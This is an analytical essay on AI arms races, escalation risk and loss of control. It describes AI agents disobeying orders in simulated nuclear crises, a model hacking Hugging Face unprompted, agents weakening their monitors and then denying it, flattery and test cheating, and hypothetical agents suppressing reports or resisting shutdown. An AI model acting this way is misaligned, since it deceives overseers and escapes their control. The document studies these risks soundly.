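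Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each one, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

These results looked stronger than they were. Multiplying the rates gives a pair of states growing at 50% and 2% a year the same score as a pair both growing at 10%, although only one state in the first pair is really racing. The two world wars also supplied most of the evidence, because Wallace counted each pair of countries separately. A single war with three states on each side can count as nine.

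Diehl (1983), in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the study for 1816 to 1970 with different rules and found no clear relationship. Only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars. About three-quarters of the wars had no such buildup before them, but this could be true even if buildups were dangerous, because most disputes had no buildup before them either.

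Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive relationship whichever ones she used, even without the controversial pairs from the world wars. The table gives one set of results from each study:

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
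| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Diehl's results, disputes that followed an arms race became wars about twice as often as other disputes, but there were only 13 of them, so this could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the results from Sample's larger set. She also found that many of the arms races earlier researchers had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war within five years. Still, about three in four of the disputes that followed an arms race in her table didn't become wars.

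None of this proves that the weapons caused the wars. Two countries that both claim a province may buy tanks because they expect to fight over it, and might have fought even with fewer. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still needed to find out whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or not at all. Counting only disputes can also make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because the data leave out any buildup that frightened a rival so much that no dispute began.

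Sample (2018), in *Anticipating War?*, later examined whether states arm because they expect a war. She found that they do, but in territorial conflicts this expectation mostly explained their final preparations, after relations had already deteriorated. Earlier buildups could have helped cause that deterioration. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether arming was a state's best way to protect itself. A country facing a determined invader might be right to build up its forces even if this made war more likely, since it could otherwise be conquered.

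By contrast, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) used 75 years of data from many countries and found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it in the long run. Much of the reduction was in conflicts inside countries, but conflict between pairs of states also fell. Higher spending did make the wars that happened deadlier. However, the paper measured military spending in general, which can rise in one country without rising in a rival.

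The most relevant result for the United States and China may come from Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*. Before the Second World War, disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars after a mutual buildup, but she found no such pattern after the war. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason, because they make a war between major powers so dangerous that a government may back down even after a large conventional buildup. That would be reassuring about an AI race as long as both sides believed their nuclear forces could survive an attack. If one side thought AI was about to put its nuclear forces at risk, the period since 1945 would be a much poorer guide to the risk of war.

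## How hurried deployment could lead to war or loss of control

According to Rendall and colleagues, a country that races for advanced AI risks losing the race, ending up in a war, or losing control of what it builds. Of these risks, only loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races.

Fear of losing the race makes the other two dangers, war and loss of control, worse. At most one side can win, and a government that dreads coming second may accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Losing the race would hurt one country, but a nuclear war or an uncontrollable AI would also hurt countries that never took part.

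### When machines respond to machines

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and far less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. Officers need part of that time to check that the warning is real, as they did when a training tape caused a false alarm in 1979. AI could help by comparing radar and satellite readings in seconds. But a rival could also use AI to plan and launch its attack faster, which would use up the minutes saved. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. They also worry that leaders would have to cope with huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of which an adversary might have manipulated.

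Automated systems can cause a crisis that none of their owners wanted, as happened in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. An American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, before recovering most of the loss. US regulators found that in one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

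The programs did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, and much of the damage came from how they responded to one another. Writers on military AI call the equivalent in combat a "flash war". Suppose two states' cyber defences respond to every hostile act with one that is r times as severe. After n exchanges, the severity is multiplied by rⁿ. The clash dies out if r is 0.9, but if r is 1.1 it is about 117 times as severe after 50 exchanges. Two governments making one move a day would take seven weeks to get that far and could change their minds at any point, while two programs making one move a second would take less than a minute.

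Neither state can measure r in advance, because r depends partly on the other's secret software. A careful state could still test its system against many imagined opponents, but a tight deadline would leave less time for these tests.

Someone could also set off such a clash on purpose. A London trader later admitted placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which misled other traders. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the 2010 crash. In a crisis between two states, a third could set off a clash by faking an attack from one on the other.

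The comparison with trading is imperfect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. However, most military action is much slower than trading, since a ship may need days to arrive and an officer usually has to authorise it to fire. A flash war is therefore most plausible between cyber defences or drone swarms, where software can choose a response and carry it out. It would become a wider war only if leaders or other automated systems treated the damage as a deliberate attack.

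### When both sides expect to win

Uncertainty about who is stronger can start a war even when no one rushes a decision. Because a lead in AI is hard to check, two rivals could both believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues draw on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war is costly for both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

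Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 15. If both think state A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 60 − 15 = 45 from a war and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. Any deal that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both. Now suppose each is impressed by its own AI, so that A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%. A will want at least 65 and B at least 45, which adds up to more than the territory is worth. In general, no deal is possible if

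p(A) + p(B) − 1 > (total cost of war) / (value of the prize)

where each p is a side's estimate of its own chance of winning. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.3. If the war would cost each side at least half the value of the prize, no amount of optimism could rule out a deal. This is one reason nuclear weapons discourage war, and why misjudging AI might be more dangerous in a conflict that both sides expect to stay small.

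Hidden cyberattacks could create this kind of false confidence. B might have planted code that can shut down A's air defences. A wouldn't know about it and would overestimate its chances, but B couldn't correct the mistake by revealing the code, because A would remove it.

Finding the code during a crisis could be just as dangerous. A's engineers might not be able to tell whether B put it there to spy or to prepare an attack, and A's commanders might want to strike while their own systems still worked. The NSA's reported use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in rivals' networks could make those rivals more likely to assume that any code they find is meant for an attack.

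A state may also attack because it expects to become weaker. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 15 in a war. A has a 60% chance of winning today but expects only a 10% chance once B's AI improves. If A fights now, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45. If it waits, B could expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war, so A could hope for no more than 25 from a deal. B might promise to give A 50 anyway, but A could not hold B to that promise.

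Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start such a preventive war soon, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Leaders who think superintelligence is fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but they may also neglect the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

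### Who decides to launch

All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*).

The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand". Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. In most accounts, officials could switch the system on during a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and couldn't contact the high command, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the power to fire rockets that would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

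On this account, people in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but with little evidence beyond the system's sensors. Perimeter may also have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. Rendall and colleagues see Perimeter as a precedent that might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A country with only a few launchers has the most to fear from a surprise attack, and it may also have the least money for testing an automated system.

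Promises about human control don't usually cover the information people receive. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American strategy that links the armed forces' command systems and relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of its five priorities is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same effort. This doesn't give AI the power to launch anything, but if software selects which of a thousand reports the president's advisers see, it can affect a launch decision even though a person makes it.

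### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) reports the best-known early test of how language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one peaceful, one starting with an invasion and one starting with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

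All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. About 7% of actions were nuclear for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training in safety or following instructions, and its output gave the reason for one attack as "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions in any scenario.

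These models are long out of date, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 still suggests that armed forces should be careful about removing a model's safety training to stop it refusing orders. Some of the difference may be due to the base model's difficulty in following instructions.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the Cold War. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were part of 95% of the games. In 76% of games at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The models differed in how far they went:

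| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

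GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who tested it only without a deadline might have considered it safe, and hurried testing makes this kind of mistake more likely.

The table makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was, because random accidents caused both of its all-out wars. In Payne's game, these accidents could make a nuclear action up to three steps more severe. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the 21 games had 46 accidents and argues that Claude may simply have been luckier.

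The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. Escalating could therefore help a model win even when a sane leader would avoid it.

### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players play two nuclear states in a border dispute. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

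League and Dawson suspect that goals cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more blame on the texts that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve but much less about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, while they discuss their doubts in private. Both explanations could be partly right. If goals matter most, military use is still worrying, since an officer who gives a planning system a task will usually give it an objective too.

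Jensen and colleagues tested eight American and Chinese models on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Running each version five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. On average, the models chose one of these two options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the two countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

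Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% exists because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the models or the way a long conflict builds up. A small risk in each answer can become a large one in a crisis with many decisions.

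The same study found that models often gave inconsistent answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such inconsistency would be a problem in an adviser even if the scenarios were unrealistic. A general who asked the same question twice could be advised to threaten a nuclear attack the first time and to show restraint the second, with a confident explanation each time.

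In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate when it would benefit everyone. They gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, each with two players and two choices. In one, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

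Overall, the models failed in 39% of cases to choose the action best for both players combined. In a prisoner's dilemma, this may only mean that a model protected its own side, as a government might want it to. The results for stag hunts are more worrying, because both players do best if they cooperate. The models cooperated 57% of the time on average, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%. The scenarios also cover subjects such as medicine and elections, so the 39% is not a measure of military behaviour.

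### What a simulation cannot show

Panda and Reddie argue that these games show how language models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Real leaders have advisers, fear for their families and can ask for more time. Most of the experiments also included no people, although no government plans to let a language model decide on nuclear war. A better test would measure whether officers make worse decisions with a model's advice than without it.

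There has never been a nuclear war between two countries, so nobody can check the results against a real one. Running more simulations doesn't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They also found that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model trained on many books about the Cold War might similarly reproduce what they describe.

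None of this makes the models safe advisers. The experiments reveal faults better than they estimate how often those faults would matter in a real crisis. They also test what models recommend, not whether they obey orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models were tested and sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. An agent that ignores orders can do harm without anyone's agreement, whereas a bad recommendation is dangerous only if someone accepts it.

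### Four steps to losing control

Loss of control could begin with an agent that is useful, slightly misaligned and very hard to replace, even if it doesn't hate people.

**An agent learns the wrong goal.** Developers reward a model for what it does in training, but Rendall and colleagues explain that many goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers train an agent to protect a military network and reward it when reported intrusions fall. It might learn to stop intruders or to suppress the reports, since either could earn a high score. Testing should reveal which it learned, but some models can now tell when they are being tested, and a developer in a hurry will run fewer tests.

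A cyber agent needs wide access, including passwords and permission to change settings, and it may need to work without alerting an enemy. An agent that hides intrusions can do little harm in a test network but could do a great deal in a real one. An army might also run thousands of copies of the same model, and every copy may share the same flaw, whereas human guards make different mistakes.

**Few people can see what the agent does.** Secrecy keeps outside researchers away from classified systems, and the agents work too fast for people to review every action. The careers of the few who can investigate may depend on the programme's success. In this example, they would judge whether the agent works from intrusion reports, which it has learned to suppress.

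**Switching the AI off becomes too dangerous.** At first an army can return to its old methods, but that gets harder once it has reassigned the staff who used them. The small team that handles a whole headquarters' targeting with Maven couldn't do all that work by hand if the software had to be withdrawn.

Suppose a commander sees the agent behave strangely and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a serious fault, which would cause 1,000 units of damage. The expected damage from leaving it running is therefore 50 units. In peacetime, switching it off for a week might cause 10 units of damage, so the commander should switch it off. In a war, the same week without defences might cause 100 units, and leaving the agent running would seem reasonable. The enemy might even have caused the strange behaviour to get the commander to switch it off.

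Up to this point, people could still stop the agent if they were willing to accept the consequences. They would lose control completely only if it could also resist. One reason it might try, according to Omohundro, is that an agent can't achieve its goal while switched off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI could copy itself across the internet, threaten to release stolen secrets or persuade people to leave it running. They also describe a security dilemma between people and machines. People who feared that an AI would resist might hurry to shut it down, and an AI that expected this might act first.

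### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of these steps have already happened on a small scale. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of the test. Nobody had ordered the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, as evidence that models already break rules "in the pursuit of reward".

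Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A few days later it described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety systems that monitored them. According to ABC News, one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

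The monitoring cases matter most for military use, because armed forces would depend on monitors to supervise agents that work faster than people. Suppose a command runs 10,000 agents, each takes 100 important actions a day, and one action in a million is seriously harmful. That makes one harmful action a day, and a monitor that catches 99% of them would miss one about every 100 days. But this assumes that an agent's faults don't affect the monitor. If the agents that behave badly also weaken their monitors, the monitors will be least reliable for the agents most likely to cause harm.

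In these cases, OpenAI could not always prevent such behaviour, even though it is a leading developer with strong reasons to do so. OpenAI is a commercial company, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Pentagon had hurried the models involved, so the cases aren't evidence that military competition was to blame. But an armed force that deployed a similar agent in a hurry would probably have the same problems, and might have less freedom to talk about them.

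### How far is this from a catastrophe?

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects around 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Nothing OpenAI has published describes harm near that scale. People found out what the agents had done, and METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in afterwards. The break-in was a serious warning, but it was not a loss of control by the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

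The gap is probably large. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task doesn't necessarily have a goal that outlasts the task. To take power, it would need a lasting goal and a plan it could follow unnoticed for months. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often couldn't give the same answer five times in a row. This inconsistency makes them poor advisers, but it is also some evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing a stable plan.

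The physical world would slow an AI down too. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. An AI that designed a new weapon would still need factories, materials and people to build it. Computers need electricity and repairs, so an AI that harmed the people who provide them could destroy itself.

More fundamentally, Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine nobody could have described a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This reply shows that Fearon's objection isn't enough to dismiss the risk, but not that the risk is high. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded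 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether safeguards fail separately or together. Suppose an AI agent must get past five barriers to cause a catastrophe, such as testing, access controls, monitoring, human review and a shutdown switch. If each barrier stops it 90% of the time and they fail independently, the agent gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts. If a rushed deployment weakens every barrier so that each works only half the time, the agent gets past all five about once in 32 attempts. The real numbers are unknown, but military pressure could weaken several barriers at once, because the same deadline can shorten the tests, widen the agent's access and make commanders reluctant to switch it off.

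## Whether states should race and what could slow them

A government might accept that rushing weakens its safeguards and still rush, because it thinks losing to a rival would be worse. Whether it is right depends on how much a lead in AI is worth and whether anything other than racing could hold the rival back.

### The case for speed

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that the United States should race. He feared that superintelligence could give its first owner overwhelming power, and that a dictatorship with that power might never lose it. If China would carry on regardless, an American pause would make China more likely to get superintelligence first and would not prevent it from being built.

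Aschenbrenner also thought a lead could make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could give up part of it to spend longer on alignment. A country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, could stop for a year to study a model that hid its mistakes. He thought the United States would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives some support to the idea that a lead could make AI safer, because in the model a leader that knows how far ahead it is takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

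But the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and a government that raced out of fear may want to keep all of it. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment while pursuing global dominance in AI. They also doubt that China would wait for the United States to reach superintelligence and then accept American terms, when it could attack first. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in Washington or Beijing.

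The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for wanting speed in her volume with colleagues, which also contains Fearon's chapter. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states don't know what their rivals' systems can do and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter transition would leave less time for such mistakes. Once AGI existed, it could forecast how a rival would react to moves such as a blockade or new sanctions. If both governments ran similar forecasts, each would better understand what the other expected.

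Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see roughly how advanced each other's AI is, from published test results, the size of training runs or the electricity that data centres use. She admits that a state which revealed this while its rival hid it could be at a disadvantage. A race gives states more reason to hide their progress, so moving as fast as she wants could make her plan unworkable. She also expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast. If the transition is that short anyway, hurrying would do little to shorten the period Kreps worries about.

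It is also hard to know whether to trust a machine's forecast of a crisis. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. It used signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the movements of political leaders. The KGB judged its agents on how much information they sent, so they sent worthless information. Even with honest data, nobody could have tested the system properly, because there were no American surprise attacks to check its estimates against. If two governments used the same forecasting system, its mistakes could mislead both of them.

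### The case against

Brundage thinks the speed of competition is itself the danger, and he has evidence that companies already cut corners on safety. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if other companies did. Their reports on new models described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks. In 2023, companies sometimes waited many months to release a finished model.

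Testers may simply have become more efficient, but Brundage replies that companies should then have been fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding agents were cheating on programming tasks. His evidence is stronger than most of the military cases for the claim that haste lowers safety, but it comes from companies competing for customers, so it doesn't show that armed forces contributed much to the haste.

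Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning an AI race would bring lasting dominance, and they argue that racing would make nuclear crises more likely and give researchers less chance of solving alignment. They also argue that the main reason given for racing, the danger that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, is just as good a reason for an agreement under which nobody gains one.

The conclusion that racing is in nobody's self-interest is true only if the alternatives would work. If an agreement were impossible and China were sure to race, a careful American lead might be safer than a careless Chinese one.

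### Is it an arms race at all?

Scharre told Rodriguez that "adoption competition" was a better description than "arms race", at least for the United States and China. AI accounted for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, or $9 billion out of about $900 billion, not much more than the 0.7% he had cited for 2020. Scharre thinks the advantage usually goes to whoever works out how to use a technology, even if someone else got it first. In 1940 many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns than the German ones, but the Germans grouped theirs together, gave them radios and broke through.

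If Scharre is right, a government has less to fear from being six months behind in models, because an army may need years to retrain its officers. The 1% figure understates what armed forces get, since private investors pay for most of the development. Scharre's description fits cyber conflict less well than tank warfare, because a hacking unit can start using a new model within days. He expects cyber conflict to see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI. A contest over adoption may also be unsafe. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which exists to speed up adoption, can waive testing rules.

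The AI Now Institute objects to both the AI race and the story told about it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use this story to justify lower standards than those for other dangerous technologies. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought society should decide how much risk to accept, and engineers should then measure whether a system met that limit. During the nuclear arms race, he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks of daily life.

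No equivalent limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say the industry has filled the gap by giving old engineering words new meanings, which they call "safety revisionism". A traditional safety case for an aircraft's control system, for example, states what the system is for and gives evidence that dangerous failures are rarer than a set limit. Testers who spend a few weeks trying to make a chatbot misbehave can find faults, but they can't establish how often the model would pick the wrong target. The AI Now Institute wants military AI to meet the older, stricter kind of standard.

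This criticism anticipated Hegseth, who treated testing as a possible barrier the following year. But the nuclear age is a less comforting precedent than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, since it included the reactor accident on the submarine K-19 and the loss of a nuclear-armed bomber over Palomares. They also blame talk of existential risk for speeding up military AI, although Brundage, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses the same kind of risk to argue for slowing down. Their best point, which doesn't depend on who is to blame, is that a race might make a government willing to accept more danger, but someone still has to specify how much.

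### How big is the American lead?

Both sides of the argument can use the August 2026 estimate that China was perhaps six months behind or less. Supporters of racing can argue that a rival is about to overtake, while opponents can argue that the lead is too short to allow much safety work.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. At the doubling time that AISI measured for cyber tasks, the leader's models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's can. If AI took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would give a 64-fold advantage. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly therefore have a much stronger case for racing, but also much more reason to fear what that AI would do.

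A country may also lose its lead suddenly if a rival steals its newest model. Brundage cites a finding by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model. But if theft is easy, a country that races ahead partly helps its rival advance too.

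### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to build advanced AI. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies with a commercial interest in the story.

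American policy hasn't been consistent either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Yet the government later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision if the two countries were in a race for survival.

The evidence about China comes mostly from what its government and companies say and do in public, so it might not reveal a secret military project. People in China have also begun to talk more about superintelligence. China could be competing hard to put AI into its armed forces without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. An American who confuses the two may treat a new Chinese drone as a sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start to race because it believed that the United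 States already was.

### What 272 experts expected

How much a race reduces safety depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. A hurried developer may still build a safe system if alignment is easy, but if it takes years of careful work, a lead of a few months won't help much, no matter who has it.

Nobody knows which is true, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated the ones they knew about and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. "Competitive dynamics", the study's name for a race between developers or states, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

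| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practice doesn't change | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

By these estimates, modest efforts would cut the danger from racing by more than half, a bigger proportional fall than for the other risks in the table. But Saeri and colleagues described those efforts very briefly, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few new company rules.

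The percentages are less alarming than they sound. The study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so an enormous cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study's definition of competitive dynamics also includes the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe systems, so the experts' estimates of how bad this effect would be can't confirm that it exists. The survey didn't separate armed forces from companies.

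### Could anyone check that a rival had slowed down?

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI. A data centre training a model to write accounting software looks just like one training a model to break into power stations, and both skills may end up in the same model.

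Brundage would start with chips, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them and a handful of companies dominate their production, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The data centres that house the chips are large and use a lot of power, so other countries can see them. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, and one country may secretly rent a data centre in another.

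Better algorithms also make chip counts less useful each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and researchers cut the number needed by two-thirds each year. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough, and they could fit in an ordinary office building. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Chip counting could give researchers several more years, which would be valuable if they used the time to develop a better method.

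Inspections can be useful even if they miss some violations. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project, the project would have about a 26% chance of staying hidden for six months and a 7% chance of staying hidden for a year. Whether that deters a country depends on how long the project takes. A country that could build a decisive system in three months would avoid detection about half the time.

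Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control would fail for AI because inspectors would have to see too many military and commercial secrets. They would rather make military AI easy to recognise, by having leading states and companies form what they call an "AI cartel" and agree on distinct hardware, digital watermarks or special safety rules for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This would be difficult because armed forces want the civilian models, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and have good reasons not to reveal where they use them.

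### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments put some promises in writing after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' versions. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled its next round for November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

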